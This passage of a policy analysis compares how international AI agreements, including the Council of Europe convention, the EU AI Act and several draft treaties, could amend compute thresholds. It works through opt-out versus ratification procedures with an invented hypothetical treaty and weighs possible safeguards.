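The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention's parties agree to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

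Under Article 28, any party, the Conference of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers (which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's members) can propose an amendment. The Committee of Ministers must approve it, and then every party must accept it. It comes into force about three months after the last acceptance. A single party can therefore block an amendment for all the others by not responding.

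This rule is stricter than the default in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which an amendment applies between the parties that accept it. One slow parliament could delay an amendment for every party. The Dutch parliament, for example, has had a five-article health amendment pending for more than four years. The drafters had a more flexible model available in a 2018 protocol to the Council of Europe's data protection convention, which provides for the Committee of Ministers to decide unanimously that an amendment will take effect after three years unless a party objects.

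The AI convention's rigid amendment clause is probably workable, because the convention contains principles and no numbers that go out of date. Parties that want more specific rules can also write a separate protocol for those willing to ratify it.

The convention does not seem to have entered into force yet. It needs five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. When Albania signed in June, there were 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no ratification for ten of them, including Albania, Canada, Iceland and Japan.

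### The EU AI Act: silence by two institutions

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose" models (those that can do many different tasks) with "systemic risk", such as testing the models for serious dangers and reporting serious incidents. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

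The Commission can change that number by a delegated act, a measure that EU legislators allow it to adopt on its own within limits they set. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union. The act takes effect if neither objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

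A new threshold under the AI Act could apply within about half a year of its adoption, whereas the Act took more than three years to pass. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720), and the Council needs a qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 governments. A country that opposes the new threshold can try to persuade the others or challenge it in court, but it cannot opt out. In treaty terms, this is tacit acceptance with a collective veto, except that institutions rather than individual states hold the veto.

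The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. Either can also revoke it at any time, a safeguard that the health regulations lack. The EU treaties confine delegated acts to the "non-essential" parts of a law, so the Commission could use one to change the threshold but not to add a licensing system for new models.

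The Commission has nonetheless not changed the threshold, which was still 10²⁵ in the version of the law dated 27 July. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were about to pass it and that experts and EU governments had called for an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements, but it decides when an amendment is necessary.

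The Commission may have good reasons to wait, since companies planning a training run want to know which rules will apply. It can also classify a single model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute, which reduces the pressure to change the general rule. Still, the case shows that even when a procedure removes the wait for consent, somebody has to start it. Any state party can propose an amendment to the health regulations, but under the AI Act only the Commission can propose a new threshold by this route, and Parliament and the Council can only stop one.

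### Draft agreements: who could change the limits?

Early proposals were often modelled on technical agencies. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation, modelled partly on the UN's aviation and shipping agencies, to certify whether countries' AI rules met common standards. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed one threshold above which states would ban training and another above which they would regulate it. The parties were to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals. The drafts of 2025 and 2026 borrow more from arms control and differ mainly in how many governments have a say.

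#### MIRI's draft of November 2025

Scher and colleagues imagine a coalition led by the United States and China, which most other countries would later join. These two countries would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body with a Director-General would do the daily work.

The Director-General can change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so either Washington or Beijing can end it by doing nothing. Under the International Health Regulations, by contrast, a state that stays silent accepts an amendment.

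The draft is less clear about changes that are not urgent. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" them, and Council decisions need consensus, which suggests that a change needs both governments' agreement. Under Article XIV the technical body "may change" definitions subject to the Council's veto, which suggests that a change stands unless either government objects. MIRI's summary supports the second reading. If that is right, an ordinary change would stand if neither government responded, while an urgent one would not. Perhaps that is deliberate, because an urgent change takes effect before anybody has checked it. The draft also sets no deadline for the veto, and negotiators would surely want one.

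The Executive Council can also amend the articles themselves. It must send its proposals to all parties and explain them, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree. Other parties may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they cannot vote on amendments or refuse them.

If such a state objected to a new rule, it could only leave. To withdraw, it would have to give 12 months' notice and claim that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making AI chips. Afterwards, other countries could still take "protective actions" against it, up to military strikes, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. None of the five treaties compared earlier puts ordinary members in this position. In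 the ozone regime, where changes also bind objectors, every party has a vote.

The paper defends this design by arguing that fewer governments can agree faster and that the two leading AI powers would shape the rules anyway. It also leaves room for more countries to join the Council. Its case against opt-outs has merit. A state that refused a lower compute limit would become the obvious place to train the banned models, so its refusal would hurt the others, as with fishing quotas. But that justifies binding every state, not denying 190 or so governments a vote on the rule that binds them, and their parliaments would notice this when asked to ratify.

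#### The earlier version

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, is a similar proposal with a different governing structure. Its Executive Council has 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority of members present and voting can change a threshold. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. No government has a veto, so the United States or China could be bound by a limit it had voted against.

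The articles are much harder to change, because an amendment needs every party's acceptance. If the Council recommends the text, however, the amendment counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. This closely resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for technical changes, except that it applies to the main text. It is a form of tacit acceptance, but one rejection blocks the amendment for every party.

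Under the earlier draft, a middle-sized country such as Brazil could be elected to the Council and vote on thresholds, and it could block any change to the articles by objecting in writing. Under the November draft, it could vote on thresholds or block changes to the articles only if the United States and China let it join the Council.

#### A cap designed to rise

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that an agreement among NATO members and China keep its limit on training compute for a fixed period, while a new organisation works out the conditions under which AI development would be safe. The limit would then rise in steps as those conditions were met. States would in effect agree in advance to conditions that nobody had written yet. Finke expects that states would be less willing to join if they had to defer to an expert council's judgement of the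 risk.

Finke would let a state that changes its mind withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a longer notice period might let an outsider catch up before the parties could respond. If that reasoning is right, the twelve-month timetable of the health regulations would be far too slow for this treaty.

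| Text | Who can change a threshold | Effect of silence | Can one state refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | no thresholds; every party must accept an amendment | blocks the amendment | yes, for everyone |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | the change takes effect after three months | no |
| If Anyone Builds It | majority of a 15-member council | none on thresholds; approves amendments to the articles after 90 days | not a threshold, but it can block an amendment to the articles |
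| Scher and colleagues | technical body, under a US–Chinese veto | ends an urgent change after 30 days; probably lets others stand | only the United States or China |
| Finke | limit rises when an organisation's conditions are met | none | only by withdrawing |

None of these texts has an individual opt-out like the one in the health regulations.

### How fast would an AI agreement have to change?

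Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI between two rival countries, either of which could secretly break it. Because the supply of computing power keeps growing during the pause, a cheater would need less and less time to reach the level at which the leader stopped, and the other side would have less time to detect the cheating and respond. In Gan's example, cooperation holds until month 18.9 and then breaks down.

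The exact month is only a rough guide because it depends on the assumptions of one example. But it suggests that governments that wanted to prolong a pause by tightening its limits would have to do so within a year or two. The quickest ordinary route for ship safety rules takes 18 months from adoption. The review conference in MIRI's draft would come after three years, so under Gan's numbers the technical body and the Council would have to act long before it met.

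Some countries could ignore an amendment in practice, even one that took effect immediately. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes security devices inside AI chips that would enforce agreed rules, with an exemption for small clusters of unprotected chips. The size of that exemption would have to be "continuously renegotiated between countries", because nothing would physically stop a country that makes its own chips from producing unprotected ones above the limit. The few countries with that ability would in practice have to agree to each change, regardless of the amendment clause. That may be the best explanation for the veto that Scher and colleagues give to the United States and China. Countries that depend on imported chips have no such leverage, so the amendment clause matters most to them.

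## Could an AI regime gain powers through opt-out amendments, and would ratification prevent it?

An opt-out procedure would let an AI regime gain powers over states whose governments never looked at the amendment. Requiring ratification would prevent that, but the treaty's governing body could still expand its powers by interpreting existing clauses more broadly, and states can't opt out of an interpretation. How much either route matters depends on the amendment, so it helps to compare two very different amendments under the same procedures.

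### An invented treaty and two amendments

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a hundred states have ratified an agreement that covers only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which few companies can afford. (*International Agreements on AI Safety* also proposes a treaty built on a compute threshold.) Two years later, the parties consider two amendments. Amendment A would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. Amendment B would require developers to get a licence before releasing a model and to monitor what their users do with it.

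A updates a rule that the parties already have. B extends the regime from training to products and private conversations, which no parliament had in mind when it approved the treaty. Suppose the governments respond like this:

| Response | Amendment A | Amendment B |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet approves in month 9 | 30 | 20 |
| Parliament approves in month 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Government refuses | 10 | 25 |
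| Nobody in government studies the text | 35 | 35 |

The timing is based on the 2024 health amendments, which took the Swiss cabinet nine months and the German parliament fifteen. At the conference, delegates from the 35 inattentive governments vote with the majority. A passes by 90 votes to 10 and B by 75 to 25, both above two-thirds, and the official notice goes out the same day. If the deadline comes before a parliament whose approval is needed has voted, its government objects, then withdraws the objection after parliament votes.

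Under ratification, an amendment binds each state from the day that state ratifies. Under the two-thirds rule, it binds all 100 parties once 67 have accepted it. The opt-out procedures follow the health regulations, so an amendment enters into force after 12 months if the opt-out period is ten months, and after 24 months if the period is 18. Under the collective veto, the amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object within ten months, and otherwise binds everyone after 12 months. A majority adjustment binds everyone six months after the conference votes.

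| Procedure | States that A binds | States that B binds | Who must act at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification by each state | 30 from month 9, 55 from month 15 | 20 from month 9, 40 from month 15 | every state that wants to join |
| Acceptance by two-thirds, binding all | none (55 of the 67 needed) | none (40 of the 67 needed) | at least 67 states |
| Opt-out, 10 months | 65 from month 12, 90 from month 15 | 55 from month 12, 75 from month 15 | states that refuse or need more time |
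| Opt-out, 18 months | 90 from month 24 | 75 from month 24 | states that refuse |
| Collective veto, 10 months | none (35 objections) | none (45 objections) | states that refuse or need more time |
| Majority adjustment | 100 from month 6 | 100 from month 6 | nobody, after the conference vote |

For both the routine update and the expansion of powers, the opt-out eventually binds 35 more states than ratification does. These are the 35 that never studied the text, and they are bound only because they stayed silent. The 65 governments that did study it end up with the same result under either procedure, with supporters bound and opponents not. When B first takes effect under the ten-month opt-out, in month 12, 35 of the 55 states it binds have never considered it.

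The 18-month period leads to the same final numbers nine months later, and no parliamentary government has to send a provisional rejection. The ten-month result depends on governments withdrawing those rejections promptly. Of the seven that rejected the 2024 health amendments for lack of time, only Germany is certain to have withdrawn its rejection. If the 20 parliamentary governments in the example never withdrew theirs, B would stay at 55 states.

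Under the collective veto, A fails even though only ten governments dislike it, because 25 supporters must also object to protect their parliaments' right to decide. With two fewer objections, A would have bound all 100 states. With an 18-month objection period, the provisional objections would disappear, and both amendments would bind everyone, including the 25 states that refused B. Under a collective veto, a longer deadline therefore lets through amendments that a short one stops, although it sounds more protective.

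Adjustment by majority vote would be quickest, but a clause as narrow as the ozone treaty's, which covers only chemicals already listed, would allow A but not B.

Sponsors could also put both amendments into one package, so that a government that wanted the lower threshold had to accept the licences too. But a contested amendment can hold up others bundled with it. When governments postponed their vote on a charge for ships' emissions in October 2025, they also delayed three "hostage" amendments, as BIMCO called them, which it considered fairly uncontroversial. One was for a new emission control area in the north-east Atlantic.

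### The case that silence lets a mandate grow

Some advocates of an AI agency expect it to gain responsibilities and see this as a merit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as its model. The IAEA's first guidelines, around 1960, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, but its inspections are now extensive and intrusive. The paper suggests that an AI agency's duties could likewise "evolve incrementally over time".

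The International Atomic Energy Agency, however, inspects states under agreements that each state concludes with it. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the agency sought wider access through an additional protocol that a state can decline to sign, as Brazil has. An AI agency with an opt-out clause could expand its powers in a similar way without needing each state's signature.

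Inattention would probably be a bigger problem for AI than for health. Every country has a health ministry with some experience of outbreaks, but few governments can judge a change to a compute threshold. Komaitis (2026) argues in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that too few institutions can independently test advanced AI, and that governments risk depending on the companies they regulate for evidence. To assess a change between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a small ministry would have to find out which models fall in that range, what they can do and who uses them. If the regime adopted two amendments a year, each open for ten months, governments would usually have one or two to consider at any time.

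A country that rejects an amendment alone may also face retaliation, although the health regulations attach no legal penalty to rejection. During the 2025 shipping talks, the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against countries that supported the emissions charge, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). A powerful sponsor of an AI amendment could make the same threat against countries that reject it. The threat would work best on countries that import all their advanced chips. Germany risks very little by sending a letter of rejection, but a country waiting for an export licence might risk a good deal.

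Amendments adopted this way can also be hard to repeal. Suppose the 35 inattentive governments in the example discover B two years later and dislike it. They and the 25 original opponents have 60 votes, but repeal needs 67. The 40 governments that support B can therefore keep it in force for all 75 states, although they could not have adopted it alone.

No critic seems to have published this argument about AI with the health regulations as the precedent. Komaitis and Nabil object to how broad a global AI body would be at the start, rather than how it might broaden later. Komaitis wants several connected institutions, as on the internet, where one group writes technical standards and regional registries hand out addresses. Nabil (2023), in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, a paper for the American National Taxpayers Union Foundation, thinks a single agency without a specific mandate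 would struggle with competing priorities and divergent political values.

Müller and Behrendt call the substantive amendments of 2024 far-reaching, but they are writing about health law. Some supporters of an AI organisation cite the WHO as a model. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, cites it and the nuclear agency as precedents for a dedicated AI body. Anyone who uses the WHO as a model should say whether they would also adopt its amendment procedure.

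### The reply: refusal works, and governments notice large changes

Under the International Health Regulations, nobody can overrule a state's rejection of an amendment, and in May 2026 thirteen states were using that right against the 2024 amendments. In the example, an opt-out procedure never binds the 25 governments that refuse B, whereas a majority adjustment binds them within six months. Most draft AI treaties give ordinary members no right to reject amendments, so an opt-out procedure would protect those states better than the drafters' proposals.

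The adopted health amendments were also far narrower than the proposals. Even *Questions about New Amendments to the 2024 IHRs*, from the Brownstone Institute, which opposes the WHO, acknowledges that most states did not support the December 2022 proposals that would in effect have turned the Director-General's emergency recommendations into orders, and that negotiators dropped the idea. Think Global Health's *The Amendments to the International Health Regulations Are Not a Breakthrough* finds no game-changing reform among the amendments considered most significant, and describes the outcome on poorer countries' demands for equity and money as a truce at best.

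The cause of the narrowing is less clear. The right to reject may have contributed, because sponsors wanted few states to use it. But the negotiators also sought consensus, which the rules did not require. An AI conference willing to pass amendments by 75 votes to 25 would have less reason to drop anything.

Large changes attract attention. Nearly 1,400 people registered for the November 2026 working group on the shipping charge, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Governments would also notice a proposal to license every chatbot. The more plausible danger is a series of small amendments. One could require licences only for the largest models, another could lower the size threshold, and a third could add a duty to keep records of misuse. A ministry might let each of these pass, although it would have rejected them as a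 single package.

The argument about speed is strongest for amendment A. On the estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP on the day of the vote would need much less by the time the new limit applied:

| Procedure | Months until A applies | FLOP needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Majority adjustment | 6 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Ratification by cabinet | 9 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
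| Opt-out, 10 months | 12 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Ratification by parliament | 15 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Opt-out, 18 months | 24 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

Ratification is quicker than either opt-out procedure for a willing government that can ratify by cabinet decision, because that government doesn't have to wait for other states' objection period to end. Opt-out is quicker for governments that would take years to ratify or would never do so.

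As with the pandemic texts, delays blamed on ratification often come from negotiation. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, point out that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement came into force 11 and 22 years after the climate convention they build on, and that the two protocols on biodiversity took 10 and 21 years. Most of that time went on reaching agreement, except for Kyoto, which took more than seven years to come into force after it was adopted. Governments ratified the Paris Agreement quickly enough to bring it into force less than 11 months after adopting it in December 2015.

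The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* gives a similar example from cybersecurity. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, a pace that the article argues could not keep up with AI. The norms did not need ratification, so an opt-out clause would not have sped them up.

### How a ratified treaty can grow without an amendment

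Suppose the invented treaty also obliges parties to "take appropriate measures against serious harm from covered models", and all 100 parliaments approved that sentence, perhaps without much thought. The conference could then decide, by the same 75 votes to 25, that appropriate measures include licensing a model's release and monitoring its users. This would have the same effect as Amendment B without amending the treaty. The decision would be addressed to all 100 states, compared with the 40 that Amendment B would have reached through ratification and the 75 through an opt-out, and no state could notify a rejection.

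Such decisions are often not binding in themselves, and opponents could still argue that the majority has misread the treaty. Russia raised this objection to the 2018 vote on investigating chemical attacks in Syria, but the investigations went ahead. The 25 could, however, refuse to carry out a duty like monitoring users, which each government would have to impose at home. The expansion is therefore most effective where the international body can act by itself.

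A regime could also gain powers less visibly, through changes to definitions. If "training" were redefined to include later adjustments to a finished model, a treaty about a few laboratories would cover every company that adapts a large model for its own use. Article XIV of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty lets its 15-member council change definitions and methods of implementation in seven articles. "Fundamental revisions" to those articles' purposes require a formal amendment, which is considered only if a third of the parties support it and which any party can block. The limits on the council's power would therefore depend largely on who decides which revisions are fundamental.

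Many lawyers recommend deliberately leaving some parts of a treaty open. Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention for AI, a treaty with broad duties that later protocols make specific. They would include precise duties from the start where states already agree, and bodies such as a conference of the parties could gradually fill in the rest. They see flexibility as useful when nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do, and fear that a rushed, specific treaty could lock in its rules for decades because multilateral treaties are so hard to amend.

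They also acknowledge that some governments would do only the minimum that a vague duty requires. Protocols need fresh consent, as a sceptical parliament would want, but decisions of the conference do not.

Governments could also regulate AI without a treaty. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("How to slow the AI race", the Greek version of an article in *Foreign Affairs*), sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI. He proposes a new standard-setting organisation modelled on the boards that oversee global finance. The best-known of these, the Basel Committee, writes capital rules for banks. Its standards have no legal force, but many countries without a seat on the committee have written them into law. A strict ratification rule in an AI treaty would not prevent a standards body from gaining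 influence in this way.

Ratification stops one way of gaining powers, and it works best when the text is precise. But precision also makes a rule on AI go out of date, which renews the pressure for a faster way to change it.

### One refusal can defeat a limit on computing power

Computing power is much more concentrated than disease. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that, in March 2025, about 75% of the performance of the largest machines was in the United States and 15% in China.

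If two of the invented states hold those 72% and 10% shares, and both are among the ten that refuse amendment A, the amendment binds 90 of the 100 parties but covers at most 18% of the computing power. If only the larger one refuses, the limit covers at most 28%, and the other has a strong reason to refuse as well. By contrast, the thirteen states that rejected the health amendments still report outbreaks under the older text, and their refusal doesn't undo other states' surveillance.

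Ratification has the same weakness, since a state that doesn't ratify isn't bound either. Binding every state by majority vote solves the problem on paper, but the state with 72% of the computing power would be very unlikely to join a treaty that let 67 others set its limit. At the UN Security Council this autumn, the American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express. Twenty countries and the EU signed a call to keep AI under human control, possibly with a global oversight body, but the United States and China did not.

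An opt-out therefore protects the strongest states best. They can refuse an amendment without fear of losing chips, and because their refusal damages the rule, the sponsors have to bargain with them before the vote. A small state's refusal changes nothing, and the state may be penalised for it. This is rather the opposite of the usual defence of opt-outs, which is that they shield weak governments from strong ones.

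Amendment B depends less on the large AI powers. Licences apply where people use a model, so if 75 states adopt them, a developer based in a state that refused must still get a licence to sell in those 75. An opt-out regime might therefore expand more easily into rules for users and products than into limits on the largest training runs. That would be a poor result both for people who wanted the treaty because of those training runs and for people who feared monitoring of users.

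Smaller states still affect whether a limit works, because developers and chips can move. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. It estimates that chips smuggled into China through 2025 provide roughly a third of the country's total computing power, though the range of its estimate is wide. A state not bound by an amendment could host data centres or pass on chips in the same way.

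Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the United States accepted a limit and applied it to its companies wherever they build, much of the gap would close, but that again depends on one government's consent.

Treaty drafters have dealt with concentration before by setting thresholds for both the number of ratifying states and their combined share of the regulated activity. To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including those of industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States, with 36%, decided not to ratify, the protocol could not enter into force without Russia, which had 17%.

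An AI treaty could say that a lower threshold takes effect only once it covers states with, for example, 95% of computing power. On today's figures, that would give the United States and China each a veto. The rule would spare the other 98 parties from a limit that the leaders ignore, but it could also leave the old limit in place indefinitely. The shares would also need regular recalculation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts China's share at about 40% in early 2022, but says that thin data may have inflated that figure.

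### Which safeguards would help?

#### Opt-out for technical annexes only

The parties could let amendments to the annexes take effect by opt-out and require ratification for amendments to the articles. In the example, A would then bind 90 states, while B would bind only the 40 that ratified it. Other treaties most often use this arrangement, but annexes aren't always limited to technical matters. The rules on seafarers' training and port security both grew through annexes alone.

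The clause would have to specify what an annex can do, perhaps allowing changes to a number or a testing method but forbidding new institutions, new duties and new groups of regulated people. Even changing a number can expand the regime's powers. If the threshold fell from 10²⁶ to 10²² FLOP, sixteen H100 chips could pass it in about a week, and the treaty would cover university departments.

The parties could therefore also limit the size of each step. If the fast procedure let them cut the threshold by no more than two-thirds a year, which matches the estimated fall in the computation needed, they could reach 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, nearly the full reduction in amendment A. The amendment procedure belongs in the articles, so that nobody can shorten the period for objecting through an opt-out amendment, as the World Health Assembly did in 2022.

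#### A fixed list of subjects

A list of subjects for the fast procedure would exclude B if it read "the training of AI models", but include B if it read "measures against the misuse of AI models". Such a list can also be read broadly, as WHO members have done with their five subjects. Phelan and Gostin regard this broad reading as a strength because it allows wider health rules in future.

How well a list limits opt-out amendments depends on who interprets it. In the dispute over the emissions charge, the International Maritime Organization's lawyers left the parties to decide the scope of the treaty. An AI treaty would do better to let perhaps ten states refer the question to an outside court or panel, and to pause the opt-out period until it rules. If the dispute concerned a threshold that becomes three times looser each year, the ruling would have to come within weeks.

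#### A minimum number of express acceptances

An amendment could take effect by silence only after a set number of states had accepted it in writing. With a minimum of 50 in the example, A would pass in month 15, when the parliamentary approvals bring its total to 55. B would fall short with 40, so the 35 inattentive governments would not be bound by it. This safeguard deals most directly with inattention, because an amendment could not pass on silence alone.

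It is hard to choose the right minimum number of acceptances. Only six governments wrote to accept the 2024 health amendments or promise to implement them, so any higher minimum would have blocked the amendments if only those letters were counted. More governments would surely have written if their letters had been needed, but the WHO's Arabic-text amendment has been short of acceptances for 48 years. A modest minimum, perhaps a quarter or a third of the parties, would be less likely to cause such a delay. However, both amendments in the example would meet it, since B has 40 supporters.

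#### Longer periods

A longer opt-out period helps governments that are already working on the text, but not the 35 that never open it. In the example, the final numbers are the same for 10 and 18 months. A lower compute limit that takes effect after 24 months instead of 12 is also weaker by another factor of three.

It makes more sense to give extra time to the governments that need it. MARPOL lets a state give notice that an amendment will not bind it until it expressly approves. With a similar option, the 25 parliamentary governments in the example would not have to reject an amendment they support. Under a collective veto, the drafters should specify that such a notice does not count as an objection.

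#### Notice to parliaments

The head of the AI organisation could send each amendment to the speakers of the national legislature as well as to the ministry. This would take almost no effort, and it would inform members of parliament of the deadline even if their government preferred not to. It would help less where the executive controls the parliament or members have no staff to advise them, and those are probably often the same countries whose ministries stay silent.

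Under a stricter version, an amendment would not bind a state until its government certified that it had laid the text before parliament. But an inattentive government would never send the certificate, so for those states the opt-out would work like ratification with less paperwork. Drafters should use the weaker version if they want the 35 silent states to be covered, and the stricter one if they want those states' consent.

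#### Expiry dates

An amendment could lapse after four years unless the parties renew it. For B, this would provide the missing way to undo an amendment. Renewal would need 67 votes, so the 25 opponents could block it by winning over only nine of the 35 governments that had overlooked the amendment. They could not have repealed it even with all 35.

An expiry date on a training limit is dangerous. Scher and colleagues want to hold back superintelligence for as long as it takes to develop safeguards, potentially decades. Over 20 years, a four-year limit would need four renewals. If each had a 90% chance of success, the limit would have about a one-in-three chance of lapsing in that time. Finke's proposed stepwise limit would instead loosen only if every signatory agreed or, failing that, if a chosen few did.

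Finke also thinks that restrictions defined by what a system can do, such as copying itself without human help, might not need relaxing, because they would target the danger directly. But nobody yet knows how to write them reliably. Until someone does, expiry dates suit new powers over companies and users better than they suit compute limits.

#### A right to leave later

Unlike the health regulations, an AI treaty could allow a late opt-out, for instance on six months' notice at any time in the first three years. The 35 inattentive governments could then opt out of B without leaving the treaty, and other states would lose little.

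The same right would weaken amendment A. A country could accept the lower limit, build up its chips while the others held back, and then give notice. A right to leave the whole treaty, which *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* includes, raises the same worry, and a government that used it to escape one amendment would also lose the rest of the treaty. Threatening to leave would help states with many chips in negotiations, but not states with none. If the drafters want a late exit, they could allow it for rules on licences and users but not for limits on training, where each state's restraint depends on the others'.
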